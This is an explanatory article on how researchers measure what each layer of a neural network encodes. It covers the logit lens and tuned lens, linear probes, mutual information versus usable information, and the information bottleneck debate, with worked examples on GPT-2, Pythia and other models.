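# Measuring layerwise information in neural networks by predicting hidden states and outputs

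## Hidden states and the two directions of prediction

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, and the list at a given layer is called a hidden state. In a large language model, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a hidden state may contain several thousand unlabeled numbers. Researchers can still measure what information it contains through prediction. They can try to predict the network's output from the hidden state, or the hidden state from the input. Repeating either measurement at every layer gives a layer profile, a curve of scores against depth.

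In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend predictors of this general type for comparing layers, checking whether a model encodes sensitive information, and finding hypotheses worth testing by other means. They warn against inferring that the model uses whatever the predictor finds.

### One token's path through a transformer

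Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. They take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and, at every position, give each vocabulary token a probability of coming next. These models vary in size. GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still study, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, according to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two newer open models with 24 and 36 layers, both with hidden states of 2,880 numbers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

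If each word in "The capital of France is" counts as one token, we can follow the fourth, "France", through the model. The model's embedding matrix $W_E$ stores one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The vector for "France", called its token embedding, is the same in every sentence and serves as the starting point, $h_0$. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position in the text, so its $h_0$ depends on both the token and its position. The gpt-oss models bring in position later, in the attention step.

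Every layer then adds two vectors to the running one:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attention}_l + \text{feedforward}_l$$

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. At "France", an attention head computes a weight for each position up to and including its own, with the weights summing to 1. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results. If the weights were 0.7 on "capital" and 0.3 on "France", the head would contribute 0.7 of one transformed vector plus 0.3 of the other. Each layer of the gpt-oss models has 64 such heads in parallel. The feed-forward step comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector, which now includes the attention result, by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

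Before each of the two steps, the model normalizes a copy of the vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Normalization changes only the copy that goes into the step and leaves the running vector at its current size.

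After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$z = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, one score per vocabulary token. The second formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

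Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularized the view of the running vector as a residual stream to which every layer adds its result. Writing out the update for all layers up to $l$ gives

$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left( \text{attention}_k + \text{feedforward}_k \right)$$

so the embedding of "France" is, literally, one of the terms in every later hidden state at that position. It does not follow that anyone can read it off again. Dozens of other vectors have gone into the same sum, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components write the negative of what is already there, which deletes it.

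The same paper analyzes a transformer with no layers, where the logits are just $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token. Such a model can at best reproduce bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token ("Obama" after "Barack"). The unembedding is therefore not the inverse of the embedding, since an inverse would return the current token. A predictor of the output can also score above chance at $h_0$, before any layer has run, so later comparisons need a current-token baseline.

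Some recent models use several parallel streams instead of a single stream with a simple sum. *mHC* (2025) develops this design, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports a language model built on a modified form of it. The hidden state at one position is a matrix of $n$ streams with $d$ numbers each. Learned matrices mix the streams, combine them into each layer's input, and distribute the layer's output back across them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly. Anyone measuring such a model first has to decide which vector to call the hidden state.

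### Two jobs for one vector

The vector at "France" starts out as "France" and has to end as a prediction of "is". According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, the stream encodes little beyond the identity of the current token at the first layer, and at the last layer the next-token prediction can be read off it with a single matrix. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist described the resulting tradeoff. The number of layers is fixed, so the longer the vector continues to resemble the input token, the fewer layers remain for turning it into the next one.

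The vector at "France" does more than help predict "is". One position later the model has to predict "Paris", and it can do so only because attention at "is" draws on the vectors at "capital" and "France". *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) describes a token's vector as having two roles, predicting the output at its own position and preserving information the model needs to build the vectors of other tokens. The preserved information can be useless for predicting the next token, so a hidden state that predicts its own next token poorly may still contain much that matters two words later.

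### Three prediction tasks

Here $x$ denotes the input tokens, $h_l$ the hidden state at one position in layer $l$, and $y$ the model's output at that position.

- $h_l \to y$, a readout of the output: how much of the model's eventual prediction can a given type of predictor already extract at layer $l$?
- $x \to h_l$, token-to-state prediction: how much of the hidden state do the input tokens, often just the current one, account for?
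- $h_l \to x$, input recovery: which input tokens can one still identify from the hidden state?

The last two measurements can give opposite results, even though they look like the same measurement run forwards and backwards. Suppose a hidden state has 2,880 numbers, one of which encodes the current token while the rest depend on context. Input recovery would be perfect, but the token would account for only a small part of the vector. Now suppose a layer always gave "big" and "large" the same vector, regardless of context. The token would account for the vector completely, but it would be impossible to tell from the vector which of the two words was the input.

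The output $y$ also needs a precise definition, since it can mean either the token that actually came next in the text or the probabilities that the model assigned. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, train their predictors on the model's probabilities because a predictor trained on the true next tokens could improve its predictions by learning things about language that the model never learned.

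All of these scores depend on how limited the predictor is. The tokens up to a given position determine the hidden state there, so a predictor that runs the first $l$ layers can predict it without error. Likewise, $h_L$ determines the output exactly. The scores measure what a restricted predictor, commonly a linear one, can do with the vector, which the notion of usable information makes precise.

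### The scores

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for predicting tokens. It is the average over positions of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the predictor gave to the correct token. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A predictor that gives the correct token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits, or 1.39 nats. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. In this example the perplexity is 4, as if the predictor were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

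When the target is a whole distribution $p$ over the vocabulary, the usual score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the predictor's distribution $q$ matches $p$ and grows as the two become more different. If the model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the predictor gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.21 bits. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.19 bits, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance. The first plots by nostalgebraist seemed to show the model's state moving far from the input after one layer and then gradually approaching the output. In an addendum, nostalgebraist acknowledges that this picture was misleading, because KL divergence does not measure length along a path. Belrose and colleagues put the model's final distribution first in the divergence.

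Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which the predictor's highest-scoring token is the target token. It is a cruder measure because it ignores confidence. A top token that scores 0.34 against 0.33 for the runner-up counts the same as one that scores 0.98 against 0.01.

Hidden states are vectors of real numbers, so predicting them calls for a different score. Explained variance, $R^2$, compares the predictor's errors with the errors of someone who always guesses the average hidden state $\bar{h}$:

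$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\sum \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

If the squared distances between the hidden states and their average sum to 200, and those between the hidden states and the predictions $\hat{h}$ sum to 50, then $R^2$ is $1 - 50/200 = 0.75$. Always predicting the average gives an $R^2$ of 0, and a bad predictor can score below 0 on new data. One weakness of $R^2$ is that coordinates with a large spread affect it most, because the sums run over all coordinates together. Belrose and colleagues found that in Pythia 12B, an open research model, two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominate the variation in the hidden states. $R^2$ for such a layer would largely measure how well those two dimensions are predicted.

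### Fitting a predictor and testing it

The most common predictors are linear or affine. A linear map multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix $A$, so each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, such as $2h_1 - h_2$. An affine map also adds a constant, giving $Ah + b$, as in $2h_1 - h_2 + 3$. The constant is useful because the layers of a transformer may add vectors whose average is far from zero, and $b$ can account for that average. Normalization is not strictly affine because the number it divides by changes with the vector, but Ferrando and colleagues note that one can treat LayerNorm as affine by holding its standard deviation constant.

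Even a simple map can have enough parameters to memorize its training data. A matrix from a gpt-oss hidden state to a score for every vocabulary token has 2,880 × 201,088 entries, about 579 million. An affine map from 2,880 numbers to a single number can fit any targets exactly on 2,881 hidden states, even coin tosses, as long as the states are affinely independent. A perfect fit on those states therefore doesn't show that they contain information about the targets.

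For this reason, researchers fit the predictor on some data and score it on other data, where memorized coin tosses predict no better than a guess. Belrose and colleagues, for instance, used separate text for fitting and evaluation where possible, and evaluated their maps on a random sample of 16.4 million tokens. Splitting the text by document is safer than splitting it by token, because neighboring positions share most of their context and a random token split would put near-duplicates on both sides.

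### Linear classifier probes

Layer-by-layer readouts in their present form go back to image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took a network, trained a separate classifier on the features at each layer, and recorded how well each one predicted the correct class of the image. Each probe had the form

$$f_l(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W h_l + b)$$

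with its own $W$ and $b$, and no training signal passed from the probe back into the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. They also acknowledged a forerunner: Montavon and colleagues had fitted linear classifiers to compressed versions of each layer's features in 2011, and had found that deeper layers needed fewer components for good performance.

On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, probe error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the raw input to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the sixteenth, rising only once along the way, from 0.76 to 0.77. Some of this decline may come from the probe receiving more numbers at later layers, which makes classification easier. To keep the features to a manageable size, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into one number, which gave the probe 3 numbers at the input, 256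 after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But the number of channels cannot explain all of the decline, because error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six consecutive blocks with 1,024 channels each.

Alain and Bengio attribute the steady improvement to deeper layers putting the existing information about the class into a form that a linear classifier can use. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no step of a computation can add information about the original input. In a transformer, the inequality applies to the hidden states at all positions taken together, but the vector at a single position can gain information because attention brings it in from other positions.

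Untrained layers can also put information into a form that a probe can use. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small network for handwritten digits before training it, and the random layers alone reduced the test error from 8% to 2%. A falling error curve therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned anything.

Their probes predicted the labels in the dataset, and each needed a new output matrix. A language model already has a matrix that turns hidden states into scores for every token. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this matrix unchanged to the hidden states of earlier layers.

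## Choosing what the score should mean

Two readouts can give the same hidden state very different scores. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows Pythia models through training and swaps their unembeddings between training steps. After 256 steps, the hidden states of Pythia 1B give a next-token loss 1.50 nats lower with the unembedding from step 1,000 than with the model's own. At step 512 the difference is 0.15 nats. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, a trained probe can tell a singular subject from a plural one before the model's own unembedding favors the matching verb. Whether those early states contain the subject's number depends on which readout is used. To measure how much information is in layer $l$, one therefore has to specify what counts as information and what kind of predictor has to extract it.

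### Mutual information

Information theory has a standard answer that involves no particular predictor. The entropy $H(X)$ measures how uncertain $X$ is before one sees anything, and $H(X \mid T)$ measures how uncertain it remains, on average, for someone who has seen $T$. The mutual information is the difference:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t) \log \frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

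Suppose the current token $X$ is equally likely to be any of four words, two nouns and two verbs. Its entropy is 2 bits. If the hidden state $T$ reveals only whether the word is a noun or a verb, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so $X$ also provides 1 bit of information about $T$.

Reversible transformations leave mutual information unchanged. One can multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix, or scramble it in some far more complicated way, and as long as the original is recoverable in principle, $I(X;T)$ stays the same. Irreversible steps can only lower it. If $T_2$ depends on $X$ only through $T_1$, as when a layer computes $T_2$ from $T_1$ and nothing else, then

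$$I(X;T_2) \le I(X;T_1)$$

This is the data processing inequality in its exact form.

### Why exact information locates nothing

Let $S_l$ be the hidden states at all positions in layer $l$, taken together, and suppose that no two prompts produce the same $S_l$. Anyone who sees $S_l$ can then work out the prompt $X$, at least in principle. No uncertainty remains, so

$$I(X;S_l) = H(X) - 0 = H(X)$$

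at every layer. The supposition is realistic, since Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that it holds with probability one for standard decoder-only transformers.

The same problem affects predictions of the output. Because $S_l$ and $X$ determine each other, $I(Y;S_l) = I(Y;X)$ for any target $Y$, such as the next token or the subject's number. Both layer profiles are flat, even at $h_0$, where the model has computed nothing. Exact information is the same whether a feature dominates the hidden state or shows up only in the tenth decimal place.

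The inequality doesn't apply to a single token position, because attention also draws on earlier positions. Take a prompt of two tokens, each a random bit, $a$ and then $c$. Before the first layer, the vector at the second position depends only on $c$, so it contains 1 bit about the prompt. If attention copies $a$ into that vector, the vector contains 2 bits. Voita and colleagues point out more generally that information can fall and then rise again at a single position, though never in a whole layer.

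Estimates on real models show some of this growth. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) feeds 262,144 text samples to Llama 3.2-1B and estimates the entropy of the hidden states at chosen positions. At a given position, the estimate is higher in deeper layers. It also rises with the number of preceding tokens, up to a ceiling that deeper layers reach after more tokens. The paper interprets the ceiling as a limit on how much token information a layer can carry. But if every longer prompt still produces its own hidden state, exact entropy keeps growing with length, so the ceiling at least partly reflects limits on what the estimator can distinguish.

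Exact mutual information is not much more useful at one position than for a whole layer. Nikolaou and colleagues' result covers the last token's vector alone, and in their tests no two prompts shared that vector, even after the first layer. Across layers, the exact mutual information at that position would jump once, when attention first runs, and then stay flat.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a definition that includes the predictor. One first chooses a class of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, for example all linear classifiers. The usable information that a hidden state $h$ provides about a target $y$ is the lowest loss the class can reach without seeing $h$, minus the lowest loss it can reach with $h$:

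$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[h](y)\right]$$

$f[h](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to $y$ given $h$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. Without input, a predictor gives the same probabilities every time, so it does best by matching how often each target occurs. If its loss on next tokens is 10 bits, and a linear readout of layer 6 has a loss of 7 bits, layer 6 provides 3 bits of linearly usable information. The definition also requires that predictors be able to ignore $h$, so the result is never negative.

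The subtraction matters because a low loss may only mean that the target is easy to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Let $X$ be equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. One target is always 0, and the other equals $X$ half the time and is 0 otherwise. A predictor that sees $X$ can reach a loss of 0 bits on the constant target and 1 bit on the other, which makes $X$ look more informative about the constant. Without $X$, the losses are 0 and 2.66 bits. The gains from seeing $X$ are therefore 0 and 1.66 bits, which correctly show that $X$ is informative only about the second target.

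Familiar scores are special cases of usable information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information, and the profiles are flat again. If the predictors output a normal distribution with a fixed variance and a mean that depends linearly on the input, log loss becomes squared error plus a constant, and usable information is $R^2$ multiplied by the total variance of the target.

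In that second case, the score depends on the target's scale. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that multiplying the target by a constant $a$ multiplies its variance, and therefore the usable information, by $a^2$. In their example, a target has a variance of 2 and a linear predictor explains half of it, for a score of 1. Multiplying the target by 10 raises the score to 100, but $R^2$ stays at 0.5. Since the scale of hidden states can differ between layers, $R^2$ is the better score to plot when they are the targets.

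### A target that linear readouts miss

The earlier example of two random bits shows how much the class can matter. Let the hidden state be $h = (a, c)$ and the target be $a$ XOR $c$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The target is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss without $h$ is 1 bit.

A linear readout computes a logit $z = w_1 a + w_2 c + b$ and gives the answer 1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The four equally likely states get these logits:

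| $a$ | $c$ | $a$ XOR $c$ | Linear logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $b$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 + b$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_2 + b$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $w_1 + b$ |

A good readout would have low logits in the first two rows and high logits in the last two. But both pairs have the same sum, $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and so the same average, $m$. Since the loss is a convex function of the logit, replacing both logits in a pair by $m$ can't increase the average loss. The readout then gives every state the same prediction. The best constant prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, which has a loss of 1 bit, so the linear readout gains 0 bits.

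Two nonlinear units are enough to solve the problem. Let $r_1 = \max(0, a+c)$ and $r_2 = \max(0, a+c-1)$. Then $r_1 - 2r_2$ is 0 for $(0,0)$, 1 for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and $2 - 2 = 0$ for $(1,1)$, which matches the target. With a logit of $10$ when this number is 1 and $-10$ when it is 0, the loss is below 0.0001 bits, and larger logits bring it arbitrarily close to 0. The small network therefore gains 1 bit from the same hidden state.

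A transformer's feed-forward step has the same form as this small network, so a layer could compute $r_1 - 2r_2$ and write it into an empty coordinate. The new state is $h' = (a, c, a \text{ XOR } c)$, and a linear readout can recover the full bit from the third coordinate. The layer leaves mutual information with the target at 1 bit but raises linearly usable information from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but a reader can use only the plain text. The data processing inequality therefore does not hold for usable information, which can rise with depth even for whole layers.

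The example also shows that the direction of prediction matters. A linear map from $h'$ to the XOR bit has an $R^2$ of 1. Predicting $h'$ from the XOR bit gives an $R^2$ of only 1/3, because the bit determines the third coordinate but carries no information about $a$ or $c$ separately, and all three coordinates have the same variance. Xu and colleagues mention a more extreme case, the one-way functions of cryptography, which are easy to compute and believed to be infeasible to reverse.

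### Choosing a class and estimating the score

A larger class of predictors can reach a loss at least as low as a smaller class inside it. If both can output the overall frequencies of the targets, their losses without the hidden state are equal, so the larger class finds at least as much usable information. But a high score from a large predictor network may reflect computation that the model being studied never does. A large predictor network can also simply learn a labeling from its training data, which researchers check for with control tasks that use random labels. Linear readouts are popular partly because they have little capacity to do either.

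Usable information is also easier to estimate. Estimators of mutual information have trouble with vectors as large as hidden states, and one well-known estimator, CPC, can't return more than the logarithm of its batch size. With batches of 1,024 examples it stops at 10 bits, far less than the entropy of most prompts. For usable information, Xu and colleagues bound the difference between the true value and an estimate from $N$ examples. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ it is no more than

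$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $B$ limits how large the log probabilities can get and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the class can fit random noise. With $B = 10$ nats, a million examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about 0.06 nats. The first term is larger for more flexible classes, and for typical classes it halves when the number of examples quadruples. The bound assumes independent examples, which neighboring tokens in a document are not, so a million tokens are worth less than a million examples here.

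Sometimes the question is what a layer adds to something already known, such as the current token. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a method that Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021 for this purpose. They train one probe on the token embedding $e$ and another on the embedding joined to the hidden state $h$, and take the difference in loss:

$$\text{gain}_{\mathcal{V}} = \text{loss}_{\mathcal{V}}(e) - \text{loss}_{\mathcal{V}}(e, h)$$

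Suppose a probe has a loss of 8 bits on the embedding, 7.5 on the hidden state and 6 on both together. The layer then adds 2 bits to what the embedding provides. Comparing the separate probes shows a difference of only half a bit, because the layer has dropped some of what the embedding contained. When Hewitt and colleagues measured what layers add to the embedding in ELMo and RoBERTa, two earlier language models, they found that deeper layers added more than separate comparisons had indicated.

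### The information plane

Before usable information had a definition, researchers tried to chart the layers with mutual information itself. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, described each layer $T$ by two numbers, $I(X;T)$ for the input and $I(T;Y)$ for the correct label. Plotted against each other, the numbers place every layer on what became known as the information plane. An ideal layer would keep what matters for the label and discard the rest, which they expressed as minimizing

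$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth. They argued that a network must compress its input in this sense to do well on new data.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, then measured both numbers during training. Their tiny network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, and learned to sort 4,096 possible input patterns into two classes. Its neurons used the tanh function, which keeps their outputs between $-1$ and 1. To estimate probabilities by counting, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into. They saw a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They believed that the randomness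 of gradient descent on small batches caused this compression, and that the compression largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

However, the exact value of $I(X;T)$ could not have fallen. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a tanh network without noise gives each input its own activations for all but a negligible set of weights, even in a layer of two neurons. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, $H(X)$ is 12 bits, so the exact value is also 12 bits in every layer throughout training. For continuous inputs, it is infinite. When they made the bins smaller, the measured curves moved up toward 12 bits and the compression faded.

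The binned score measures how spread out the activations are. The input determines the bin, so $I(X;\text{Bin}(T))$ is the entropy of $\text{Bin}(T)$. If all 4,096 inputs land in different bins, the score is 12 bits. If training pushes them into two equally full bins, the score falls to 1 bit, even though the activations inside each bin still differ.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) traced the effect to tanh. As the weights grow, most inputs push a tanh neuron's output close to $-1$ or 1, so the outputs pile up in the two outermost bins. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to 0 and leaves positive ones alone, the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. Tanh networks compressed about as much when trained on the full dataset at each step as when trained on random batches. They also found networks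 that did well on new data without compressing, and others that compressed and did badly.

Goldfeld and colleagues interpreted the measurements more sympathetically. They added a little random noise to every hidden neuron, which makes $I(X;T)$ finite and lets it change. In the tanh network it fell during training, as inputs of the same class gathered into tight clusters. Saturation wasn't the only cause, because a version with linear neurons compressed too. A version with constrained weights barely compressed, yet it classified 98% of test cases correctly, against 97% for the version that compressed. Clustering does occur, but the case that it makes networks generalize is weak. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already warned that mutual information reveals little about a deterministic function, and had recommended adding noise. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided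 the estimation problem by studying quantized networks, whose neurons take a limited set of values, so the mutual information can be calculated exactly.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) revive this approach for language models in *Learning is Forgetting*. They scale each hidden state to length 1, compare it with a set of random directions, and assign it softly to the nearest ones. The entropy of these assignments replaces the entropy of the bins. They find expansion followed by slow compression during the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model, while the 1B version never compresses much. Across 47 models, the ratio of output to input information correlates with benchmark performance at 0.52.

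That correlation may be useful for comparing models, but the numbers don't describe individual layers, because Conklin and colleagues average over all of them. The numbers also don't measure exact information. If every hidden state determines its prompt, it also determines the current token, and exact information about that token can't fall during training. Training instead changes how the states spread over directions. Conklin and colleagues say that they don't estimate the true entropy and that they compare models only on the same data. Strong compression would also be surprising in a transformer, because residual connections tend to inhibit it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes.

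Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use learned codes instead of bins. A separate network summarizes a block of hidden states as one entry in a codebook, and they calculate the mutual information between codes. They prefer this to probes because no predictor learns the target. But the result still depends on the choice of codebook. In one experiment, the network reduces each block, 591,360 numbers on average, to one of 256 codes. This caps the result at 8 bits whatever the hidden states contain, so they interpret only comparisons within the same setup.

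### Matching the quantity to the question

The same layer can score high on one of these quantities and low on another without contradiction, so researchers have to decide what question they want to answer before they choose a score.

| Question | Quantity | Predictor class |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hidden state determine the prompt in principle? | Mutual information with the prompt | Any function |
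| Does the model's own unembedding already give the final prediction at this layer? | KL divergence from the model's output | The unembedding, with nothing fitted |
| How much of the model's output can a simple readout extract? | Usable information about the output | Linear or affine maps, fitted for each layer |
| Is a property such as subject number available after a little more computation? | Usable information about the property | Small nonlinear networks, reported next to a linear score |
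| What does the layer add to the current token? | Conditional usable information | The same class with and without the hidden state |
| How much of the hidden state does the current token account for? | $R^2$ | Linear maps from the token embedding, or one average state per token |
| Which input tokens can one still identify? | Accuracy, or usable information about the token | Classifiers over the vocabulary |
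| Do hidden states cluster as training proceeds? | Entropy of bins or codes | None, but the bins or codebook must stay fixed |

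## Predicting the model's output from each layer

One way to predict a model's output from layer $l$ is to act as if the model ended there. The logit lens takes the hidden state $h_l$, applies the model's final normalization and multiplies by its unembedding:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_l)$$

The model itself would first add the results of the remaining layers:

$$z = W_U \, \text{norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{feedforward}_k\right)\Big)$$

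The logit lens therefore treats the contributions of layers $l+1$ to $L$ as zero. At the last layer, there are no later contributions to omit, so the lens gives exactly the model's output. The lens needs no fitting, and a single run of the model supplies the hidden states for every layer.

### The logit lens on GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, using the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3 as input. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. The next layers gave tokens of the right part of speech or style, and by the middle layers the model's final top token usually ranked high. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers gave "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", they gave "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with "oregressive". After "175", the lens gave "million" and then,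 at later layers, a comma. The comma was the model's final prediction, although the text continued with "billion".

The right token can also score low until very late. In a prompt that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. The hidden state may have contained the word earlier in a form that the unembedding misses, or attention may have copied it from the first occurrence only near the end. The logit lens can't distinguish between these two explanations.

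A network could compute the same outputs as GPT-2 while rotating its hidden states differently at every layer and undoing each rotation inside the next layer. The lens would then return meaningless predictions. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the running vector, so earlier content stays in place unless a later layer changes it. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favors many small changes over one large change. For example, a single weight of 1 has a square of 1, while ten weights of 0.1 have squares that sum to 0.1.

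### Where the logit lens fails

These are only tendencies, and other models follow them less closely. On GPT-Neo, a family of open models, the lens recovered little. Running each hidden state through the model's last layer before the unembedding, as nostalgebraist tried, helped only partly. In a sample text shown by Belrose and colleagues, GPT-Neo 2.7B still gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

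In two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token is often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-2, the top token is almost never the input token after the first layer. A layer profile for BLOOM would therefore partly measure how long the input token remains visible, while one computed with the same formula for GPT-2 would not.

The lens can also be biased toward particular tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues average the lens's probabilities over all positions in a large body of text, do the same for the model's final probabilities, and compute the KL divergence between the two averages. If the model gives "the" an average probability of 5% and the lens gives it 1%, the lens is biased against "the", even if it gives the word a high probability at some positions. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the bias is around 4 to 5 bits at most layers and persists until the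 very end of the network. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

Such a bias makes it hard to interpret the layers as successive revisions of a forecast. A good forecaster's revisions are unpredictable, since any foreseeable change should already be in the forecast. With the biased lens, we can predict before seeing any text that the probability of "the" will tend to rise by the last layer.

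### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. Replacing the remaining layers with zero also drops their average contribution, which the unembedding may depend on. Hidden states also drift, with their variation lying along different directions at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for both with a fitted affine map at each layer, called a translator:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W_U \, \text{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

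The vector $b_l$ makes up for the missing average, and the matrix $A_l$ realigns the directions. FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, the accompanying software's documentation, describes the changes between layers as rotations, shifts and stretches.

For example, suppose the vocabulary is just "Paris" and "Rome", the unembedding takes the first coordinate as the logit for "Paris" and the second as the logit for "Rome", and normalization does nothing. Suppose also that layer 10 stores the two scores in the opposite order, and later layers swap them back. If $h_{10} = (1, 3)$, the logit lens gives "Paris" a probability of 0.12. A translator matrix that swaps the coordinates gives $(3, 1)$, which raises the probability to 0.88.

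The training objective is to match the model's final distribution $p$:

$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \text{softmax}(\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\big) \right]$$

The model's own weights, including $W_U$, stay fixed during training. Every translator starts as the identity, with $A_l = I$ and $b_l = 0$, so the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens before training.

Belrose and colleagues trained the translators on text from each model's pretraining validation set where they could get it. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, they used the Pile, a public collection of text. They cut the documents into chunks of 2,048 tokens and trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

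Keeping the model's unembedding leaves far fewer parameters to fit. For the gpt-oss models, each layer's translator matrix would have 2,880 × 2,880 entries, or about 8.3 million, while a new output matrix for each layer would have 579 million. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new output matrix took considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often gave worse perplexity.

### Gains over the logit lens

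On the Pythia family and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model in the original tests, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, and its layer profiles varied less between models. It also had much less bias on GPT-Neo 2.7B. On BLOOM 560M, it had substantially lower perplexity whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer, so the translator provides an improvement that nostalgebraist's earlier fix does not.

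Translators fitted to one model can also work on a closely related one. Belrose and colleagues fitted a tuned lens to LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. On general web text, the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than for a lens fitted to Vicuna itself. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

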